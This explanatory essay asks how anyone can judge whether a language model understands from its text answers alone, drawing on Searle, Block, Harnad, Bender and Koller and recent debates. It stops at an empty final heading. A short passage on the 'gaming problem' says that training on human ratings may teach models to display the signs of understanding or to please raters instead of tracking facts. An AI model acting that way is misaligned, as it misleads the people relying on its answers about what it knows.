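# How to tell whether a language model understands when it can only answer in human language

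## What understanding means, and why text makes it hard to judge

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Its developer usually then trains it further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Most users of well-known models such as ChatGPT and Claude can judge whether the system understands what it writes only from the ordinary-language answers it gives to their questions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand. Some of the disagreement is about the facts of the systems, and much of it is about what "understand" means.

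Suppose a user tells a model that a manager, asked about a colleague, praised only his punctuality, and the user asks what the manager thinks of him. The model replies that the manager probably doesn't think much of him. Asked why, it explains that listeners expect a speaker to mention the best thing they can, so a manager who mentions only punctuality must have little else to praise. This is a decent explanation of damning with faint praise, and a teacher who heard it from a pupil would probably accept that the pupil understood. The model's answer is harder to judge because its training text almost certainly contains plenty of advice on how to read a lukewarm letter of recommendation. The model may have some grasp of how people use praise, or it could be repeating that advice.

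### How a language model is made

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how language models are usually trained. The developer collects a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text or supply a description of what it is about.

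The developer then trains the model in shorter rounds, starting with examples of instructions and suitable responses. Human raters judge the model's outputs, and further training pushes it toward the kind of answer they preferred. "Reasoning" models get extra training in writing out intermediate steps before they answer, often on tasks where a program can grade the result. Training therefore directly shapes the output an examiner looks at, making it resemble first what people write and then what they approve of.

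Many sceptics argue that if a system only predicts words, it only matches patterns in words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view. On this view, the model has in effect counted, on an enormous scale, how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" and how often it precedes "cat". They reply that a training goal tells us little about how a network meets it. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with evolution, whose "goals" of survival and reproduction are simple but which produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This seems right, but it only removes an argument against understanding. Whether a given model does more than match patterns remains open until somebody examines that model.

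### Three senses of the word

What to look for depends on what "understand" means. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review of work in philosophy and cognitive science by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, points out that AI researchers often leave it unclear whether a good test score *is* understanding or only evidence of it. The review sorts the existing accounts into families, and three senses cover most of the debate.

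In the ability sense, understanding a concept or a body of knowledge means being able to use it correctly across many cases, including new ones. This view has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. On this idea, you understand "bottle" if you can use the word properly in different situations, whatever goes on in your head. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a version of this view. He thinks a mathematics student should practise the moves until they master them, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. Most people who build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI systems) work as if they held this view too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for roughly this ability, and distinguishes it from the embodied, human kind, which it says language models lack.

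In the model sense, a system understands a subject if it has an internal representation that mirrors the subject's structure and produces the correct answers. (The "model" here is a model of the subject, like a model of an engine, not the language model itself.) Freeborn (2026) defends an account of this type in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On this account, a system that has only memorised its training data understands nothing, because it has captured none of the regularities behind the data. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a network has one internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions and in several languages. At the second, it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that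 generates them.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, also belongs in this camp. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reported a talk in which Hinton described how models turn words into features, let the features interact and use the result to predict the next word's features. Hinton then said "that is understanding". This standard is much looser than Freeborn's, and almost any working language model would meet it.

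Understanding a word in the experiential sense means grasping what it stands for by having felt or perceived it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't felt love, even if she knows the word. Understanding another person's grief may be similar. Writers on AI mostly bring up experience to reject it as a requirement for understanding or to deny that machines understand. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) makes a strong form of the denial. It ties understanding to will and consciousness, holds that mathematics can model neither, and concludes that no machine will ever understand anything. The argument depends on the claim about mathematics, so a reader who doubts that claim has no reason to accept the conclusion.

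Some philosophers add a historical condition, that a system's concept of a strawberry counts only if actual strawberries helped cause it, perhaps through the people who wrote about them. This condition can accompany a definition of understanding as either an ability or an inner model.

Different senses of "understanding" can lead to different judgments about even very simple machines. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the matching entry in a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates half of *g* times the time squared, the Newtonian formula that ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the real measurements include the effect of air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A scientist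 who cares about internal structure will choose EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

If the question is about a time that isn't in the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION works as before. This is why the words "including new ones" matter in the definition of the ability sense. Without new cases, a big enough table would pass. Neither program has experienced falling, so both fail in the experiential sense. A person who has fallen off a ladder passes in that sense but may be unable to do the calculation.

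### Understanding and consciousness

In its experiential sense, understanding is close to consciousness, and people often conflate the two. For most of these debates, a creature or system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature or system. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, follows the philosopher Ned Block in calling this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishing it from access consciousness, which only requires information to be available to many parts of a system at once. Masley argues that current models understand, without assuming that they have any phenomenal consciousness. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) also gives an account of understanding that takes no position on sentience or on having a body.

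Philosophers haven't settled whether understanding can be fully separated from consciousness. Chen and colleagues report that earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding needs consciousness, while some recent ones think that conscious imagining is essential to it. Their example is the size of the Sun, which has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. Most people who know this figure still learn something when they see the Sun and the Earth represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. This seems like a gain in understanding, but someone who could already reason with the ratio understood something before seeing the comparison. The example therefore shows at most that experience deepens understanding or adds another kind.

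A person can be fully conscious and understand nothing of what they hear, as when they sit through a lecture in a language they don't speak. People can also feel they have understood something when they haven't, like a student who feels ready for an exam and then fails it. So a researcher can ask whether a model understands in the ability sense or the model sense without asking whether it is conscious. This doesn't work for the experiential sense, because if understanding grief requires having grieved, a system that feels nothing can't understand it.

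### Why a short talk usually works between people

People used the concept of understanding long before there were machines to apply it to. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that it serves as a quick proxy for robust competence, meaning competence that holds up when conditions change. Everyone depends on others to fly planes, treat illnesses and repair engines, and needs to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. Watching someone work takes a long time and shows only a small part of what they can do, mostly under routine conditions. It can also mislead, because two people with identical track records may differ in how they would handle something new. Asking a few questions is faster and, Queloz and Beckmann argue, often more reliable.

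The questions work because they get at what lies behind the competence. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in the model sense: a system understands a domain if it possesses a mental model, sensitive to the domain's structure, that helps it predict and compress the data there. Nobody can observe such a model directly in another person, so people go by signs. Queloz and Beckmann list five:

- principled explanation, which is stating briefly the principles that make the thing work;
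- accurate prediction of cases the person has not yet seen;
- success on hard cases, where a memorised routine would break down;
- handling counterfactuals, or saying what would happen if conditions were different;
- patterned error, which means that the person's mistakes follow from the limits of their model and don't crop up at random.

A good mechanic shows all of these. She can explain why a stuck thermostat makes an engine overheat, predict what the temperature gauge will do, diagnose an engine that behaves strangely, and say what would change if the coolant ran out. When she gets something wrong, another mechanic can usually see the reasoning that led to the mistake.

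Queloz and Beckmann say that these signs are fallible, and that they work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without having the mental model. The qualification matters because the difficulty comes from the limits of human memory. Nobody could memorise enough explanations of engines to cover all the questions a stranger might ask, so the easiest way for a person to answer them is to understand engines. A language model's training text, however, contains more explanations of engines than any mechanic will ever read, so the reason a short talk is reliable with people doesn't carry over to the model.

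There is a second reason to expect the signs to behave differently in machines. Queloz and Beckmann describe the forming of a mental model as a trade-off between two lengths. Call the mental model *M* and the data *D*. L(*M*) is the length of a description of the model, and L(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever still needs describing in the data once the model has done its predicting. A good mental model makes this sum as small as possible:

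L(*D*future | *M*) + λ L(*M*)

The number λ sets how much simplicity counts compared with accuracy. Johannes Kepler achieved both when he replaced Tycho Brahe's long catalogue of planetary positions with three laws that also predicted new positions. People are pushed towards simplicity because their memory is limited, experts have to show their understanding quickly to gain trust, and teachers have to convey theirs to pupils by talking. A system trained mainly for predictive accuracy faces much less of this pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to end up with "opaque" understanding, meaning high predictive power that rests on a model too complicated for anyone to state. They think this already describes many neural networks and large climate models.

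Explanations are harder to interpret as a sign of understanding when they come from language models, because the text these models learn to predict is full of elegant explanations, and human raters reward clear ones. This training pushes models to explain well, but it doesn't necessarily shape the inner workings that produce the rest of their answers. A model could therefore give a textbook account of a subject while relying on different inner workings to solve actual problems. Researchers use the name "potemkins" for the errors a model makes about a concept after passing the questions that should show it has grasped it. A system can also have a good inner model that it can't put into words. Principled explanation, the sign people rely on most in conversation, is therefore probably the weakest of the five here.

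Patterned error can also be hard to recognise. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. This could mean that the errors are erratic, with no understanding behind them, or that they follow a pattern human examiners aren't used to. We can't use the list of indicators to choose between these readings, because it relies on someone recognising the pattern.

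### Three faults of the language channel

Apart from these differences between people and machines, language itself is a poor tool for judging understanding. It has three faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

The people who came up with words like "heavy", "sour" and "see-through" had muscles, tongues and eyes, and so did everyone they talked to, so they could leave most of what these words involve unsaid. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a case where this seems to matter. In a classic psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is in it. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, often failed to recognize that the person could now see the popcorn. Other researchers later found that spelling out what transparency implies eliminated many such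 errors. The model apparently had less trouble reasoning about beliefs than working out what "transparent" implied. A newer model may never make this mistake, but an examiner still can't tell from its correct use of "sour" whether it connects the word to anything besides other words.

The training text already contains good answers to most questions, in textbooks, solved exams, encyclopedias, advice columns and a large literature on whether machines can understand. Researchers call the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data contamination. A developer can find and delete exact copies of a test, but close relatives are harder to deal with, because even a question about faint praise that a user makes up on the spot has thousands of them in the text. Training on human ratings adds to the problem by rewarding the signs of understanding that examiners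 look for. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. Contamination shows only that a correct answer could have come from memory. Keller and Eisenmann also cite several studies in which models generalise beyond their training data.

The examiner reads human meaning into the reply. Conversation between people depends on this habit, because speakers say only a fraction of what they mean and listeners supply the rest. The habit becomes a fault when the listener supplies something the speaker didn't have. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the involuntary body language of its trainer, who was the one doing the arithmetic. The wording of a question can cue a language model in a similar way, and a charitable reader can complete a vague answer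 without noticing.

Readers can also underestimate a model. If they have already decided that it understands nothing, they will discount a good answer as easily as charitable readers overrate a bad one. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see human-like capacities in animals "anthropodenial", and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A model may fail a test of reasoning about beliefs because it couldn't produce the required answer format, just as a child may fail one because she didn't understand how the question was worded. Masley thinks denying AI such capacities has become a habit, and notes that nobody minds saying that a forklift lifts things, although only animals once did.

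### What a test result is worth

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they cannot observe personality or intelligence directly either. They judge a test by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks against this standard. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Contamination is also a concern, because 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones and 38.2% took questions from human exams and other existing sources.

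A test's validity also depends on who takes it. Chen and colleagues use the example of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored within the top 10%. When a law graduate gets a high score, examiners infer that she has the knowledge, and to some extent the experience and flexibility, to practise law, because that is usually true of law graduates who score well. A model with the same score has no legal experience and may not have the same ability to deal with new cases. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that had done well on established benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and it gives poor construct validity in some of those benchmarks as the most likely explanation.

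A second tool, from statistics, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the ratio is close to one, the evidence is almost no help in judging the hypothesis, however impressive it looks. The ratio makes it easier to see what each fault of the language channel does. Sample answers in the training text lower it by making a good reply more probable even without understanding. The bodily origin of words mainly weakens evidence of understanding in the experiential sense, because a system that has never tasted anything can learn to write about sourness just as people do. A generous examiner misrecords the evidence, so the ratio is applied to a better answer than the model gave.

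### Where language is still the only channel

For the leading models, language is no longer quite the only evidence an examiner has, although everything above assumes it is. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models also process images, audio or video, which they turn into tokens like any other input. Products add web search, memory and programs that the model can run. Chen and colleagues therefore advise anyone who asks whether "it" understands to say what "it" is: a type of network, one particular trained model, that model with its tools, or the model and its human user together.

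The premise holds in full for a model that takes in and produces only text. Pictures reduce the problem of lacking a body and senses. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that a system with both images and words understands strawberries more deeply than one with words alone, though it still has no experience of eating one. But pictures don't remove example answers from the training text or stop readers from interpreting replies charitably. Tools can help more, because nobody has to interpret a reply to know that a model's program runs correctly or that its proof passes an automatic checker.

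But many of the things people most want to know can't be checked this way. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright describes giving ChatGPT a scene in which a teacher humiliates a student in front of the class. He asked it what a classmate who is attracted to the student's girlfriend would feel. No program can check the answer, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it sounds right. The same goes for the colleague and his punctuality, for what an apology was meant to achieve, and for anything a model reports about its own states. On these questions, a model with a camera and a code interpreter is in the same position as one that has only handled text.

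## Philosophical arguments about whether meaning can be learned from text

When an examiner has only a model's answers, it matters whether any answers could be enough to show that it understands. Philosophers were arguing about this long before language models existed. Some of their arguments conclude that no program can understand anything, or that no system can learn meaning from text alone. If either were right, testing would be pointless. Other arguments conclude that text contains most of what a learner needs.

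### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some AI researchers held that these programs literally understood the stories, a claim Searle (1980) argued against in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

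John Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside hand him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, some background information and a set of questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and he still doesn't understand a word. The argument goes like this:

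1. Searle in the room carries out the same program as the computer and gives the same answers.
2. Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. So carrying out a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle argues that having the right program isn't enough for a machine to think, because the symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that rules govern how they combine but they stand for nothing. He still accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether people could build another kind that thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his target as functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on what plays those roles.

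Defenders of the "systems reply" reject the third premise. They say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding something too.

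Searle's answer to the systems reply, that the man could memorise the whole rulebook and still not understand Chinese, is less decisive than it looks. It assumes that a person must understand whatever a part of him understands, which defenders of the systems reply deny. Searle fairly objects that their only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the answers are good. But his own evidence against one is the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese, and on the systems reply that report doesn't show whether the subsystem does.

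Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that Searle's Chinese room seems convincing because it resembles the software of 1980, in which a programmer wrote fixed rules for symbols that had no built-in relation to each other. Nobody writes the rules of a trained network, and words with related meanings end up with similar internal representations. Kim doesn't claim that this refutes Searle, who could answer that a trained network is still a program and that the man in the room could do its arithmetic by hand. But GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has more than 100 billion internal numbers and uses nearly all of them to compute each token, so at one multiplication a second the man would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook are a poor guide to what a process on that scale would understand.

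The "robot reply" is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to things in the world. Searle points out that this concedes that handling symbols alone isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. If he is right, adding pictures to a language model won't make it understand either, because the model receives them as more tokens.

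Searle grants that if a robot behaved like a human across a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until we found out that a formal program produced the behaviour. When critics object that we know other people understand only from how they behave, he answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The Chinese room can't serve as a test of understanding, because Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument is most persuasive about understanding in the experiential sense, because it depends on what the man in the room is aware of. If understanding is an ability, the room as a whole has it by stipulation.

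### A machine that only looks up answers

Searle says little about how his rules work, so a defender of the systems reply can always suppose that they do something sophisticated. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block rules out that defense by describing a machine whose workings are very simple. He uses it to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

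A team of programmers lists every conversation that a person could type in an hour and stores in a machine the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

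1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.
2. The machine isn't intelligent. In Block's phrase, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

To support the second premise, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays well, but his play is evidence of their skill and not of his. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

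The obvious objection is that the table would be too big. Suppose a conversation is 500 words long and the vocabulary has 20,000 words. The number of possible texts is

20,000^500 = 10^(500 × log₁₀ 20,000) ≈ 10^(500 × 4.3) = 10^2150

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, far fewer than the entries in a table of every possible 500-word text. The table would still be too large without the gibberish that makes up most of it. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10^500 texts would remain. Block estimates 10^1500 for an hour-long conversation of about 100 sentences. No physical system works this way, and language models are far smaller than such a table. GPT-3's parameters, for example, fit into a few hundred gigabytes.

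Block accepts the arithmetic but says it doesn't affect his argument. He is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. Someone could change the definition to require that the sensible answers come from a process whose demands don't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system. Anyone who adds it has accepted his point that a system's answers alone don't settle whether it is intelligent.

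The size of the table does matter to an examiner of real systems. A model that handles a long conversation unlike any that people have had before can't be reading its replies from a list, so it must be working them out somehow. This slightly strengthens the case that models understand. But Block also suggests a simpler machine, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's remarks into questions. A table can also cover the questions people ask most often, though not all of them, so a good answer about how to boil an egg could still come from something much like Block's machine.

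### Words explained only by other words

Even if we look inside a system and find that it does more than look up replies, its words may still not be about anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. A learner who knows no other language can look up one string of shapes and find another, but never gets from the shapes to the things they stand for. People who use the dictionary can interpret its entries, but they supply the meaning themselves.

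Harnad asked a narrower question than Searle did, which was how a system's symbols could mean something, whether or not the system understands them. He was more hopeful than Searle, and proposed combining symbolic programs with neural networks. His argument applied to programs that handled discrete symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière pose the same problem for language models, which turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers. A model learns which vectors go with which others, but this doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about something in the world, such as coconuts.

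Two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, turned this into an argument against language models in particular. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean the words themselves, as marks or sounds. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
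2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
3. No learner can work out a connection from one end of it.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and listens for a long time, until it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, describes the two situations in which Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail. In one, A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for making it and asks what B thinks. In the other, a bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a bear, and nothing B said earlier would answer A's messages.

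The octopus argument contains two claims. The first is that conversation will reveal that the octopus doesn't understand. This may well be true of an octopus that has heard only two people talk, but current language models have read a great deal about bears, sticks and catapults, and they give usable advice on all of them. The second claim is that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, even while the conversation is going well. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that if the octopus had to pick out which object was a coconut, its skill with the word wouldn't help. If Bender and Koller's premises are right, more text can't remove this difficulty.

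In 2021, Bender and other colleagues gave the sceptical view its slogan, "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the phrase describes a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to go together, with no access to what they mean. Kim sees it as a restatement of the Chinese room argument. The phrase also implies that the system has no communicative intention, meaning that it isn't trying to get anything across. Piantadosi and Hill also dispute this. They think large models probably do some implicit planning as they produce a sentence, though less than people do.

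### Meaning from the relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill dispute the first premise of Bender and Koller's argument. They say the octopus story relies on an unsupported assumption that reference, the link between a word and a thing, is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such accordions exist. People also used "morning star" and "evening star" for a long time without knowing that both refer to Venus, so the two phrases can't have meant the same thing to them.

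According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, sell them online, or print them larger than a house, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, everybody knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card. If meaning works like this, a model that has learned these relations from text has learned a large part of the meaning.

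Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. They accept that the octopus is missing something, and compare it to people who know about water without knowing that it is H₂O. Such people lack part of the concept, but nobody would say that "water" means nothing to them.

The best objection to the idea that meaning can be learned from text is that relations between words don't determine what the words are about. For example, a text-only model can learn that "left" and "right" are opposites, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. These sentences would fit together just as well in a mirror image of our world, where everything we call "left" is on the other side, so the relations between them don't determine which world they describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue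 more generally that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something outside the network has to explain why a system's network is the right one for our world. They allow an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may come entirely from how they combine with other expressions. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that a theory of meaning based on inference still needs some contact with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

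It is hard to say how much of the meaning this leaves out. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a few examples were enough for a text-trained model to match its colour words to actual colours. This suggests that, at least for colour, a model can learn most of the meaning from relations between words and needs only a few examples to connect those words to the world. The objection still holds for a system that has no such examples.

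### Meaning inherited from the people who wrote the text

Text may supply the fixed points after all. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who handled it. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this reply to the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, who argue that a model trained on a community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way a new speaker does.

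Coelho Mollo and Millière work out what this would take by drawing on theories of how brain states come to represent things. They find two conditions that nearly all these theories share in some form. First, the state must carry information about the thing because of some causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, the system must have a history of selection or learning that gives the state the function of carrying this information. A state can be wrong only if it has such a function. Smoke doesn't have one, so smoke without fire isn't an error. Some cells in the visual part of the brain do have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent what is there if they fire when there is no edge.

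Language models plausibly meet the first condition through the people who wrote the training text. The second is harder to meet, because basic training gives a model the function of predicting the next token, and success at this depends on the text and not on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training meets the second condition. When raters reward true answers and penalise false ones, the model acquires the function of getting facts right, and its false statements become misrepresentations. On this view, a text-only model could refer to things in the world, while a model trained on images might not if its training gave it no function that concerns the world.

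This argument answers Bender and Koller's third premise by giving a route from text to the world that doesn't require the learner to have encountered the things words refer to. Its weak point is that raters reward what they believe to be true, or what sounds true, so the model's function may be to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation needn't be accurate to count as one, because prey animals represent predators even though they raise many false alarms. That doesn't settle whether the model's function is to track facts or to please raters. Training on problems that a program can grade avoids this difficulty, though mainly in subjects like code and mathematics. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding to ask about, but holds that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

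Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models understand anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that. A person can refer to enriched uranium while knowing almost nothing about it, so a model's words could likewise refer to things the model doesn't understand.

### Meaning as use

Followers of Wittgenstein hold that the meaning of a word lies in its use, so they would say it is a mistake to start by looking for a link between words and things. In their view, if a model uses a word properly in every conversation we try, there is no further fact about whether it understands the word.

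Block's machine is a problem for this reply if "use" means only producing the right sentences, because the machine does that too. Wittgenstein meant more by "use". In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him a slab. Using the word includes fetching the right object, and text contains only the spoken part of the exchange. The reply therefore gives less support to models that only write than it first seems to. A model that acts as an agent, for example by booking a flight someone asked for, comes closer to Wittgenstein's assistant.

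### What it takes to predict text

Sceptics often describe next-word prediction as a shallow goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in interviews in 2023 that doing it well requires a great deal. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to have followed the plot and weighed the clues. His argument runs roughly as follows:

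1. People write in response to the world and to their own thoughts about it.
2. Predicting their writing very well requires a model of what they were responding to.
3. Training pushes a network towards predicting very well.
4. So training gives the network such a model.

Piantadosi and Hill give a similar argument and some support for the second premise. Astronomers could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so the text contains clues to the concepts. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result by Norman Packard and colleagues, which showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions by tracking a single measurement over time. Text is also a very limited record of what people know, but such a record can preserve a surprising amount of information.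 Their other example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although nobody gave it data on zinc ions.

The second premise is true of perfect prediction but doubtful for anything less. Before Kepler, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using a system of circles upon circles that did not match how the planets actually move. A network might do the same with language. It could also name the culprit because its training text includes reviews that give away the ending. Since people write many false things, a network that predicts their writing well has to model their mistakes as well as the facts.

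The third premise also has a gap, because training improves a network's predictions but may not improve them enough to require the right model. The argument gives a reason to expect that some networks will model what their text is about, but it can't show that any particular network does. Researchers have since looked for such models, for instance in networks trained on the moves of a board game.

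### The linguists' dispute of 2025 and 2026

Linguists' own version of this debate began with *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal published responses from about 25 groups of critics and supporters. Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguists can learn about language from language models, even though the models don't replace linguistic theories.

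Some critics thought this gave the models far too much credit. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called them "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas human language comes from a mental system that builds nested structures. Elliot Murphy and colleagues argued that the models pick up statistical regularities but don't infer grammar as people do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the reply by Futrell and Mahowald (2026), calls the underlying mistake the "String Statistics Strawman". Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that simple word statistics can't capture grammar, and the critics conclude that language models can't either, because they learn from strings of words. But a system that learns from strings may represent much more than strings, just as children learn from a stream of sound and can represent more than sounds.

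This seems meant to prepare for the evidence that Futrell and Mahowald then offer. They cite experiments that intervene on a network's internal activity and have found nested grammatical structure there. They admit that the structure is sometimes wrong and doesn't always generalise as it does in people. They also object to some of the tests used by the other side. One asks a model to pretend that "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer themselves.

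In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan points out that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a sentence diagram, so a model's failure to draw one proves little. He also disputes the claim in *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan calls this an insult to people's intelligence, since 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week and could presumably tell competent language from parroting. His point about the child is good, but the one about users is weak. ELIZA understood nothing, yet Block recalls that its inventor's secretary asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

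Philip Resnik makes a more careful objection. He asks why, if aliens learned to produce language by reading everything humans had ever written, we should expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. He adds that sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark. Resnik can accept this, because he doubts only that good performance tells us about the human mechanism. His doubt also applies to understanding, since a model that gives the same answers as a person may reach them by a method that fails in conditions where the person's would work.

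Futrell and Mahowald write that it is now hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all". Their case is stronger than their opponents' on grammar and everyday usage. But most of the dispute concerns sentence structure, and a system could have flawless grammar without knowing what a coconut is. Bender and Koller's claim about reference and Bender and Hanna's denial of communicative intent are largely separate matters.

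### What argument alone can settle

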